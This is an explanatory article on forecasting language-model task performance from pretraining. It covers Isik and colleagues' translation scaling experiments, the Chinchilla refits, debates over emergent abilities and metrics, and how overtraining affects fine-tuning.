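# Berivan Isik's scaling results and the debate over forecasting AI capabilities from pretraining

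## What it means to forecast capabilities from pretraining

Forecasting capabilities from pretraining means estimating how well a language model will do a task from facts about its pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, usually a large amount taken from the web. Later stages adapt the model to instructions or to particular tasks. The largest models cost so much that developers can usually train them only once. So they first train a series of small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and extend it to the size they plan to train.

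Berivan Isik, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, led a test of the limits of these formulas. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on web text, trained them further to translate, and checked whether the amount and kind of pretraining data predicted translation quality. It often did, but not in every case. This mixed result is part of a wider dispute over how much anyone can predict about an AI system's abilities.

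### One translation model, from web text to score

Suppose a developer wants a model that translates English into French. The model has three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its pretraining text is half English and half French. Both choices match one of Isik and colleagues' set-ups. They pretrained for a million steps, each on a batch of 256 sequences of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), for a total of about 131 billion tokens.

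At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Pretraining loss is the average over many positions in general text, so lower is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.30 is therefore a perplexity of about 10, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

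Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the whole training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for estimating it that the field still uses. Each token requires about two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the model and about four in the backward pass, which computes the corrections. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes roughly 6*ND* operations. For the translation model, that is 6 × 3 billion × 131 billion, or about 2.4 × 10²¹.

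The pretrained model has processed plenty of English and French, but little text that pairs the two. Fine-tuning continues the training on English sentences with their French translations. The developer can then measure downstream cross-entropy, which is the same kind of loss as before but computed on the French side of the translation examples. The developer can also measure downstream performance, which is a score for the translations the model produces.

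BLEU, the most common translation score, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. Suppose the reference translation of "The cat is sitting on the mat" is "Le chat est assis sur le tapis", and a model produces "Le chat est assis sur un tapis" (on *a* mat). Six of the model's seven words appear in the reference, as do four of its six word pairs, three of its five triples and two of its four runs of four words. BLEU is the geometric mean of those four fractions, with a penalty for output that is too short. Here it is 0.64, or 64 on the usual scale of 100, so one wrong word lowers the score by 36 points. COMET, a newer score, is a quality rating produced by a separately trained model.

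### The power law for loss

The basic scaling law for loss, when only the amount of data varies, is

$$L(D) = E + \frac{A}{D^{\alpha}}$$

*L* is the loss and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that no amount of data can remove. Some of it remains because even an ideal predictor cannot be sure of the next word, and for a model of fixed size, some is due to the model's limited size. *A* sets how much loss more data could still remove, and the exponent *α* sets how quickly that loss falls as *D* grows.

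Kaplan and colleagues found the first such laws to cover model size, data and compute together. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, and the loss fell as a power law in each of the three. Doubling the number of parameters, for instance, cut the loss by about 5%. Their formula for data set no minimum loss, although they noted that the loss would have to level off at some point.

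The floor comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and fitted

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

in which the last term does the job of *A*/*D*^*α* above. They also overturned a piece of practical advice. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending a tenfold increase in compute mostly on size, with a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They put part of the difference down to the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which training takes smaller and smaller steps. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for every run, so a run read off halfway looked worse than a run planned to end there. To test their own advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla,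 with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the compute that had gone into Gopher, a model of 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. A compute figure alone, then, does not fix even the loss. One also has to know how the developer spent it.

Hoffmann and colleagues published inaccurate coefficients for this formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula to them. They traced the errors to rounding and to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. Their corrected fit gives *E* = 1.8172 for the constant, *A* = 482.01 and *α* = 0.3478 for the model size term, and *B* = 2085.43 and *β* = 0.3658 for the data term.

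For a model with three billion parameters, the size term is 0.244. Adding it to 1.817 gives a floor *E* of 2.061, and the formula reduces to the simple law with *A* = 2085.43 and *α* = 0.3658.

| Training tokens *D* | Removable part, *A*/*D*^*α* | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.458 | 2.52 | 12.42 |
| 100 billion | 0.197 | 2.26 | 9.57 |
| 1 trillion | 0.085 | 2.15 | 8.55 |

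Every tenfold increase in data leaves 43% of the removable part of the loss. The first tenfold increase in the table lowers the loss by 0.26 and the second by 0.11. At the 131 billion tokens of the translation example, doubling the data would lower the loss from 2.24 to 2.20. These coefficients apply to Hoffmann and colleagues' text and tokens, and a real English–French model would have its own. Isik and colleagues use a formula of the same shape for downstream cross-entropy, a different quantity with different coefficients.

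Those small differences affect how far the law can be trusted. In the example, an error of 0.04 in the predicted loss is as large as the improvement from doubling the data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it. When the formula was fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones got worse as the gap in compute widened. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, classes the power law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental regimes.

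Developers have also moved away from the conditions that the early laws described. On the corrected fit, about 20 tokens per parameter give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many models are now deliberately trained far beyond that ratio, because a small model trained on a lot of data takes little compute to run. The translation model, at about 44 tokens per parameter, is a mild case of this over-training.

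### Three kinds of forecast

Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues made it possible to forecast the loss from compute or data. A second kind of forecast predicts a task score from the loss, such as the translation model's BLEU score given a loss of 2.24. The two can be combined. *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* fits one curve from compute to pretraining loss and a second from loss to performance. A third kind predicts the task score directly from compute or data. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues do this for benchmark accuracy in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, with the ratio of tokens to parameters held fixed. Isik and colleagues do it for translation, with a formula that predicts the score from the number of pretraining tokens.

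An accurate forecast of the loss is not enough to predict the BLEU score, partly because the loss depends only on the probability of the right word, while the model's output also depends on the probabilities of other words. In the sentence about the cat, the model has to choose between "le", the right word, and "un" after "assis sur". Suppose an early version of the model gives "le" a probability of 0.30 and "un" 0.25, and a later version, after more training, gives "le" 0.40 and "un" 0.45. The loss at that position falls from 1.20 to 0.92. But a model that always outputs the likeliest word now writes "un", and the BLEU score for the sentence drops from 100 to 64.

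Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, identified this mechanism in multiple-choice tests, where accuracy depends on how much probability the model gives to the specific wrong answers. Over thousands of test items many such flips cancel out, which is presumably why task scores often do follow smooth curves. They will not cancel out if more pretraining raises the probability of many of the wrong answers together.

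Pretraining loss is an average over every kind of text in the collection, and translation draws on only a small part of it. Training on more English web pages can lower the average while teaching the model almost nothing about French. Fine-tuning also changes the model after pretraining and before the translation test, so an advantage at the end of pretraining may shrink or vanish.

A strong correlation between loss and scores can also mislead. Scaling studies compare models that differ greatly in size, and over such a range nearly every measure improves together. The correlation is therefore little help in comparing two models of equal size that differ only in their data. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *When Scale is Fixed*. They built 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model and tried to predict which of any two would do better after fine-tuning.

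The direct route avoids some of these difficulties but has others. It works only if the small models' scores already carry some information. If every small model guesses at random on a task, there is no curve to extend. This problem is most severe for abilities that researchers call emergent, which seem to appear abruptly in larger models. The direct route also assumes that the large model will follow the same training recipe as the small ones, including the data and the ratio of tokens to parameters.

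Developers still want forecasts of task scores, because people use models to perform tasks. Patel (2026), in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, describes building a model as a long series of comparisons between text collections, recipes for the later stages, and architectures. Patel counts loss among the flawed signals for these choices, despite its smoothness. Schaeffer and colleagues note that forecasting the payoff reduces the risk of a very expensive pretraining run, and they quote OpenAI's view that a sense of a model's capabilities before training "can improve decisions around alignment, safety, and deployment".

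According to Schaeffer and colleagues, governments and economists want capability forecasts for regulation, taxation, safety and estimates of economic impact. A loss of 2.24 is hard to convert into effects on jobs or potential for harm. Their forecasts also need to be more precise, because a regulator who asks whether next year's model will be able to do something dangerous needs to know roughly what it will score, while a developer choosing between two datasets only needs to know which will produce the better model.

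### Isik and the move beyond pretraining loss

Isik received her doctorate from Stanford in 2024 under Sanmi Koyejo and Tsachy Weissman. Much of her earlier research was on compression and on training models across many devices with little communication. At Google, she worked on improving evaluations and the prediction of performance at scale for the pretraining of Gemini, the company's main family of models. She now runs evaluation and measurement for the reinforcement learning that trains Gemini's coding abilities.

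Through 2025 Isik gave a series of talks titled "Beyond Pretraining Loss" at Berkeley, Princeton and elsewhere. According to the abstract for an early one, Bilkent University's *Beyond Pretraining Loss* (2025), scaling laws are useful for predicting pretraining loss, but the loss alone does not capture how pretraining data and task performance interact. The abstract proposes predicting the task score directly, which is the third kind of forecast.

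Isik has also organised workshops on the subject. She was lead organiser of *Evaluating the Evolving LLM Lifecycle*, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025. Its topics ranged from scaling laws and emergent abilities to the potential risks of larger models. In October 2026 she helped to organise the Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*, which also brought in people from policy, including Elham Tabassi, an invited speaker who was formerly chief technologist of the US AI Safety Institute.

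Koyejo, Isik's adviser, co-wrote three of the papers in this debate: the 2024 translation paper, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues' paper on multiple-choice tests, and an earlier paper led by Schaeffer, from 2023, which argued that many apparently emergent abilities are products of the way researchers score them. Where the three papers agree, they are somewhat weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

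Isik's own papers are written for people who build models. The translation paper offers a procedure for deciding whether a collection of text is worth further pretraining, and makes no proposal about regulation. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with Isik as senior author, examines how far benchmark results at the end of pretraining carry over to results after fine-tuning, and offers guidance to practitioners choosing benchmarks and data.

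## Controlled experiments that fine-tune the model

Isik and colleagues tried to predict task scores directly from the amount of pretraining data. They used T5, a Google design in which one half of the network reads the source sentence and the other half writes the translation. Their main experiments used a three-billion-parameter version, and a smaller set repeated them at 770 million. The pretraining text came from web pages in English, German, French and Romanian, with each run using either one language or a mixture of two. No run repeated any text, so each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through a run, corresponds to a pretraining set of a known size.

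Isik and colleagues fine-tuned selected checkpoints to translate from English into German, French or Romanian, and measured BLEU and downstream cross-entropy each time. They also varied the amount of translation data, using sets of 6 million, 31 million and 3 billion tokens for German and 42 million, 210 million and 21 billion for French. The Romanian sets were smaller, from 625,000 to 312 million tokens.

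This design isolates the effect of more pretraining text on a given model. It cannot be used to forecast how a larger model would perform with the same text, because two sizes are too few to fit a scaling law for model size, and Isik and colleagues did not fit one.

### A formula for translation scores

Their log-law gives the score *f* after pretraining on *D* tokens:

$$f(D) = \left(\log(A \cdot D^{\alpha})\right)^{\beta} = (\log A + \alpha \log D)^{\beta}$$

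The logarithm is natural, and *A*, *α* and *β* are coefficients to fit. If *β* is 1, every tenfold increase in data adds the same number of points. The gains shrink with each tenfold increase if *β* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

For the model pretrained on half English and half German, then fine-tuned on 6 million tokens of translations, the fitted values are log *A* = −180.75, *α* = 9.00 and *β* = 0.75. At 10 billion pretraining tokens, log *D* is 23.03, so the bracket (log *A* + *α* log *D*) is about 26.5. Raising that to the power 0.75 gives a BLEU score of 11.7. At 100 billion tokens, the bracket is 47.2 and the score is 18.0. At 1 trillion tokens, well past the end of the actual run, the formula would give 23.7. Below about 530 million tokens, the bracket is negative and the formula has no meaning.

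Each fit used the four checkpoints with the least pretraining and was tested on the later ones. When the pretraining text was half English and half the target language, the prediction error for BLEU was at most 0.061. This error is a Huber loss, not a number of BLEU points. Huber loss squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, which keeps one outlier from dominating.

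Pretraining mattered most when translation examples were scarce. Increasing pretraining from 10 to 100 billion tokens raised the fitted score by 54% with the smallest German set, about 6% with the 3-billion-token set, and 1.5% with the 21-billion-token French set. With these larger sets, the pretrained models did little or no better than models that started from random parameters and trained only on translations. A forecast of the final score therefore also has to account for the fine-tuning data.

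Isik and colleagues report fine-tuning for 300 steps, but that figure is probably a misprint. It comes to about 20 million tokens, less than 1% of the largest German set. They also report that fine-tuning took five to seven hours on hardware that completed a million pretraining steps in 15 to 20 hours.

### The score falls while the loss improves

French was the exception. When models were pretrained on English text alone and fine-tuned on 42 or 210 million tokens of translations, BLEU at first rose with more pretraining, as the formula predicts. Past a certain amount, it stalled and sometimes fell, even though downstream cross-entropy kept improving along its power law. The same happened after pretraining only on German or only on Romanian, but not after pretraining only on French.

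The smaller model also deviated from the law after English-only pretraining. COMET scores fluctuated and sometimes fell too, so BLEU's reliance on exact word matches is unlikely to explain the drop. Isik and colleagues also ruled out BLEU's penalty for short output, because the translations were long enough that it never applied. BLEU fell because the translations contained fewer word sequences that matched the reference translations.

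A model can get better at predicting French and worse at writing it. Cross-entropy is measured by having the model predict each word from the correct preceding words. When it translates, it has to continue from its own earlier words, so one bad choice can spoil the next. A wrong word can also overtake the right one, as "un" overtook "le" in the earlier example. Isik and colleagues do not establish which of these explains their results.

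The result conflicts with a formula that Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, proposed to link the two measures:

$$\text{BLEU}(L) \approx C e^{-kL}$$

Here *L* is the cross-entropy on held-out translations, and *C* and *k* are positive constants that depend on the language pair and how text is split into tokens. Under this formula, every fall in *L* raises BLEU. If *k* were 1, for instance, a fall of 0.1 would raise the score by about 10%. No choice of constants can therefore fit the French results, in which BLEU and cross-entropy fell together.

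Gordon and colleagues studied a simpler case, though, using models with at most 56 million parameters that learned from translations alone, with no pretraining. They also warned that the relationship becomes noisy below 15 BLEU. That noise probably does not explain the French result, since the curve fitted to the 210-million-token set passes through roughly 25 to 30 BLEU at 10 billion pretraining tokens. For English–German, Isik and colleagues' data fit the exponential formula. The formula therefore seems to hold in some settings and fail in others, and pretraining on the wrong text can make it fail.

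A developer who looked only at cross-entropy would conclude that English, German and Romanian text were all worth adding to a model meant for French. Isik and colleagues call that "a poor decision" and advise judging pretraining data by the task score instead. The developer pretrains for as long as the budget allows, fine-tunes a checkpoint now and then, and fits the log-law once there are three scores. If the predicted score is good enough, pretraining continues. If it is too low, or the measured scores stop following the curve, more of the same text is probably not worth adding. If no curve fits, the developer can compare the best checkpoint with a model trained only on translations.

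### Does data alignment explain the break?

Isik and colleagues attribute the break to poor data alignment, meaning the pretraining text does not match the translation task well enough. They score alignment by language, using hand-set weights of 1 for text in both languages, 0.8 for the target language alone, 0.7 for the source language alone, and 0 for neither.

| Pretraining text | Alignment score | English–German | English–French |
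|---|---|---|---|
| Half English, half target language | 1 | Law holds | Law holds |
| Target language only | 0.8 | Law holds | Law holds |
| English only | 0.7 | Law holds | Law breaks |
| Neither language | 0 | Law holds | Law breaks |

The score sorts the cases in the French column correctly. But the law holds for German even at a score of 0, and for Romanian after English-only pretraining, so someone with a new language pair and a score of 0.7 could not predict whether it would hold. Isik and colleagues suggest that text in the target language helps more because the model has to generate that language. This fits the French results but does not explain the German ones.

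Isik and her coauthors also propose treating a poor fit to the log-law as a sign that the data are probably misaligned. This is a sensible warning sign, but it risks being circular as an explanation, because the failed fit is itself the evidence for the misalignment that is supposed to explain it. The warning also comes late. The French scores followed the law at first, so a forecaster with only the early checkpoints would have had no reason to distrust the curve.

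The formula is so flexible that a good fit is weak evidence for it. Across the published fits, *α* ranges from 0.00003 to 380 trillion and *β* from 0.01 to 11,100. With three coefficients fitted to four points, very different values can produce nearly the same curve. One of the French fits that failed, for English-only pretraining and 42 million tokens of translations, has log *A* = 1.00, *α* = 0.0000257 and *β* = 11,100. With these values, the expression is almost exactly proportional to *D* to the power *αβ*, or *D*^0.29, so the log-law becomes a power law in which the score nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in data. BLEU cannot go above 100, so any real system would eventually fall short of that curve. The drop in the score itself is better evidence for a reversal than the shortfall from the curve.

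The published errors do not separate good fits from bad ones either. The two French fits that failed have errors of 0.042 and 0.034, both smaller than the 0.061 error of a French fit that held.

Evidence from outside translation is thin. In an appendix, Isik and colleagues fine-tune the English-only model on SuperGLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. They plot seven tasks and name five that follow the log-law, but their tables of coefficients and errors cover only translation. They first presented the paper at a 2024 workshop, under a title about large language models. The 2025 version, for the main ICLR machine-learning conference, is titled *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance in Machine Translation*, which describes the evidence better. A third version, from January 2026, returns to the broader title.

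### Twenty benchmarks before and after fine-tuning

Isik's follow-up with Fan and colleagues covers more tasks and uses instruction data, which is closer to what developers use to fine-tune chatbots. They trained models of 240 million and one billion parameters on nine data mixtures, one for each pairing of three sources of web text with three proportions of web text, code and reference material. They tested every model on 20 benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. For each benchmark, they computed the correlation between the two accuracies across the nine mixtures. A high correlation means the mixture that scores best after pretraining will probably still score best after fine-tuning.

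The average correlation for accuracy was about 0.5 for the small model and 0.6 for the larger one, but it varied widely by benchmark. HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, reached 0.99 at both sizes. For WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the correlation was −0.07 at the small size and −0.43 at the larger one. A developer could reasonably use HellaSwag to choose a mixture, but using WiC would be no better than guessing. For the models' confidence in their answers, the average correlation fell with size, from 0.66 to 0.41.

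With only nine mixtures, the correlation for a single benchmark is imprecise. The usual way to compute a confidence interval for a correlation is to transform it with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which turns 0.6 into 0.693. The standard error on that scale is 1/√(9 − 3), or 0.408, so the 95% interval runs from −0.107 to 1.493, which is about −0.1 to 0.9 when transformed back. A correlation of 0.6 on a single benchmark is therefore compatible with almost no relationship and with a very strong one. The average over 20 benchmarks is more precise, but by less than it would be if the benchmarks were independent, because they all share the same nine mixtures.

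The most problematic result for forecasting comes from a filter that keeps only educational web pages. Compared with ordinary web text, the filtered text raised accuracy on language-inference tests, which ask whether one statement follows from another, by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters but lowered it by 4.4 points at one billion. A developer who used the small model to choose data for the larger one would have picked the worse option for these tests. On science questions, the filter helped at both sizes, by 2.1 and 2.5 points.

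There are two reasons to be cautious about the reversal. Fan and colleagues changed the source of the code data along with the web text, so the filter may not account for the whole difference. Also, one of the four inference tests has only 56 questions, so if the four tests count equally, eleven changed answers on that one would move the average by almost five points.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

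In the French experiments, the loss after fine-tuning kept improving while the score fell. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a different failure, in which more pretraining improves the base model but can worsen even the loss after fine-tuning.

"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" reports an experiment in which checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, were fine-tuned on dialogues to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model's benchmark results improved throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction-following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions. Its results were no better than those of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Models with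 seven billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but by then they had been trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with some 3,000 for the smaller model.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models, of 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the trained models' parameters and measured the loss on general text. The noise raised the loss more in models that had trained longer. As pretraining increased, the loss after adding noise first fell and then rose, because the extra damage from the noise eventually outweighed the gain from extra pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate (the size of the training steps) produced the same pattern. Choosing the best rate for each model removed the rise on some tasks but not on others.

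They also worked out a case simple enough for a proof. A two-layer linear network learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. If a feature has strength *σ*, learning it reduces the loss by *σ*². But it also gives the noise something new to disturb, at a cost of 2*dγ*²*σ*, where *d* is the width of the network and *γ* the size of the noise. The net change in loss is

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

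Learning strong features helps the disturbed network, but once the remaining features are weaker than 2*dγ*², learning each additional one makes it worse. The small experiments behave in much the same way, even though real language models are not linear and fine-tuning is not random noise.

Later work attributes part of the problem to the learning-rate schedule in pretraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that lowering the rate during pretraining leaves the model in a sharper region of the loss, where small parameter changes do more harm. They also found that fine-tuning with smaller steps preserves more of the model's earlier abilities, even when the final fine-tuning loss is the same. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained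 models of one and eight billion parameters at a constant rate. These models did better after fine-tuning than models pretrained with the usual schedule, although the latter could look better before fine-tuning.

In Isik and colleagues' translation runs, the learning rate fell tenfold between step 10,000 and step 1,000,000. Later checkpoints therefore differ from earlier ones in learning rate as well as in the amount of text, but the log-law models the whole difference as an effect of the text. The schedule cannot be the only cause of the break in the French results, since the same kind of schedule produced smooth curves for German, but it might have contributed.

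Weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every training step, has a similar effect on forecasts. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to four billion parameters that differed only in this setting. In one group of one-billion-parameter models, the usual value of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, 2.6088. Values of 0.3 and 1.0 gave losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064, yet both models did better than the first after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. The larger gap in loss is about 0.10. Under the corrected Hoffmann fit, training a three-billion-parameter model on ten times more data lowers its loss by about the same amount. Models with lower pretraining loss still tended to do better after fine-tuning, but Han and colleagues caution that each group has at most ten models.

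The same problem occurs outside ordinary language. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) pretrained models to fill in hidden symbols in molecules written as strings, then tested them on 36 chemical prediction tasks. Increasing model size, data or training time lowered the pretraining loss, and larger models generally did better on the tasks. With a model of 4.87 million parameters, however, results after fine-tuning levelled off before the end of the first pass through the pretraining data, and on some tasks they got worse. The learning rate was constant after a short warm-up, so a falling rate cannot explain this. But a single pass covered 42.4 billion tokens, about 8,700 per parameter, which is an enormous amount for so small a model. Two other measures taken during pretraining also failed to predict the task results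 reliably. Sagawa and Kojima recommend testing checkpoints on a small sample of the target task, much as Isik and colleagues do for translation.

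## Scaling fits and re-analyses of benchmark scores

Most research on predicting task scores skips fine-tuning and tests pretrained models directly on benchmarks. This takes less compute, so researchers can compare a hundred or more models instead of a few checkpoints. Some papers report that benchmark scores are almost as predictable as the loss, while others report that most tasks follow no reliable scaling law. Much of the disagreement arises because the papers predict different scores and include different tasks.

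### Emergence and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so it cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. This worries safety researchers because a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

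| Chance of getting each token right | Expected wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |

The model improves by the same amount in every row, but the exact-match score stays close to zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 200 questions, a model in the first row has an 82% chance of getting none right, so it would seem to lack the ability. Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and his coauthors acknowledge, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

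They tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, the ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to appear abruptly as the models got larger. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match.

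Schaeffer and colleagues also checked BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, over 92% of cases used either exact match or a multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The outputs of Google's LaMDA models were public, so they could be rescored. The jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. This rescoring is stronger evidence than the 92% figure, which does not correct for how often BIG-Bench uses each metric.

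They could also create jumps deliberately. The error of a small image-reconstruction network fell smoothly as the network grew, but the network appeared to gain an ability suddenly when they counted only images with an error below a chosen cut-off.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage exists only because of the "choice of metric". The paper itself concludes only that some claimed abilities are mirages, and leaves open whether others are real. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled emergence. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all. In some cases, training runs that differ only in their random seed fall into two separate groups. The average over many runs can then rise gradually while any single run jumps,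 so the average is a poor guide for a developer who can afford only one run.

### A predictable metric may be the wrong one

Someone who uses a model for addition needs the exact answer. Schaeffer and his coauthors recommend smooth metrics for forecasting, but they also note that the best metric arguably depends on what people want. A forecaster could predict the smooth quantity and convert it to an exact-match rate, but the conversion magnifies small errors. If the forecast for *p* is 0.90, give or take 0.02, the exact-match rate for ten tokens could be anywhere from 28% to 43%.

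Isik and colleagues' translation results are harder to explain. BLEU and COMET both give partial credit, yet both sometimes fell while cross-entropy, a smoother measure, kept improving. Schaeffer and colleagues class BLEU as a sharp metric, partly because a translation that shares no run of four words with the reference scores zero. But sharpness alone cannot explain why scores fell as cross-entropy improved. In the ten-token example, the exact-match rate rises whenever *p* rises, so the metric exaggerates the change without altering its direction. Something other than the shape of the metric must therefore have caused the drop in the French scores. A forecaster who had followed the general advice and switched to cross-entropy would have missed that drop.

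### From log-likelihood to accuracy

In their 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues followed the calculation of a multiple-choice score step by step to find where it stops tracking compute. They used twelve benchmarks and five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. For every question, they computed the correlation between each family's scores and its training compute. The figures below are for ARC Challenge, a set of science questions.

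1. The calculation starts with the log-likelihood of the right answer, which is its loss with the sign reversed. About 90% of questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75.
2. Exponentiating the log-likelihood gives the right answer's probability among everything the model could write. This preserves the order of the models, so rank correlations stay the same.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the right answer's share. The wrong answers now matter, and only about 40% of questions still had a correlation above 0.75.
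4. The last step turns the shares into a Brier score or into accuracy. The Brier score changed the correlations little, while accuracy lowered them further.

As an example of the third step, suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the three wrong ones 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The right answer has half the total, so the model picks it. A larger model gives the right answer 0.04 and the wrong ones 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01. The log-likelihood of the right answer improves from −3.91 to −3.22, but its share of the total falls from 0.50 to 0.33, and the model picks a wrong answer. The Brier score, for which lower is better, worsens from 0.34 to 0.71.

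This qualifies the advice from 2023. The Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear, but a smooth curve can still be hard to forecast, and the Brier score does not restore the predictability lost when a score depends on the wrong answers.

Part of the further loss at the fourth step occurs because accuracy on one question is either 0 or 1, which limits its rank correlation with compute. Even if a family of models switches from wrong to right exactly once, halfway up the range of compute, the correlation is only about 0.87. If the switch comes in the first or last quarter of the models, it is below 0.75. This does not explain the larger drop, from 90% to 40%, which happens before the probabilities are converted to accuracy.

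Schaeffer and his coauthors also argue that these shifts do not cancel out over many questions. Probability that moves from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only if one of them is nearly as probable as the right answer. To predict accuracy, a forecaster would therefore have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. The probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together with compute, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of a wrong one can vary by several orders of magnitude.

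### Averages and single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, could predict an average of benchmark scores well, which suggests that such shifts sometimes cancel out. They trained 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter.

Their first formula predicts the loss of over-trained models:

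$$L(C,M) = E + \left(aM^{\eta} + bM^{-\eta}\right)C^{-\eta}$$

*C* is training compute and *M* is the number of tokens per parameter. This is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula rewritten on the assumption that model size and data have equal exponents. The exponent on *C* does not depend on *M*, so over-training raises the loss somewhat for a given amount of compute but does not change the rate at which the reducible part of the loss falls as compute grows. Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, from small runs that used 300 times less compute than that model.

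The second formula converts the loss into an average error rate on benchmarks:

$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

Here *ε* is the error rate of a model with very high loss, and *k* and *γ* are positive constants to fit. Accuracy is one minus the error rate, so this is Gordon, Duh and Kaplan's formula for BLEU with a constant added. Like theirs, it cannot describe a score that gets worse as the loss improves.

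Gadre and colleagues chained the two formulas to predict the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, using 20 times less compute than it took to train the model. The table shows how far off the predictions were, as a percentage of the true error rate, for the average of 17 tasks and for three of those tasks individually.

| Pretraining text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
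|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 28.96% | 15.01% | 79.58% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.21% | 14.39% | 25.73% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.06% | 16.55% | 81.96% |

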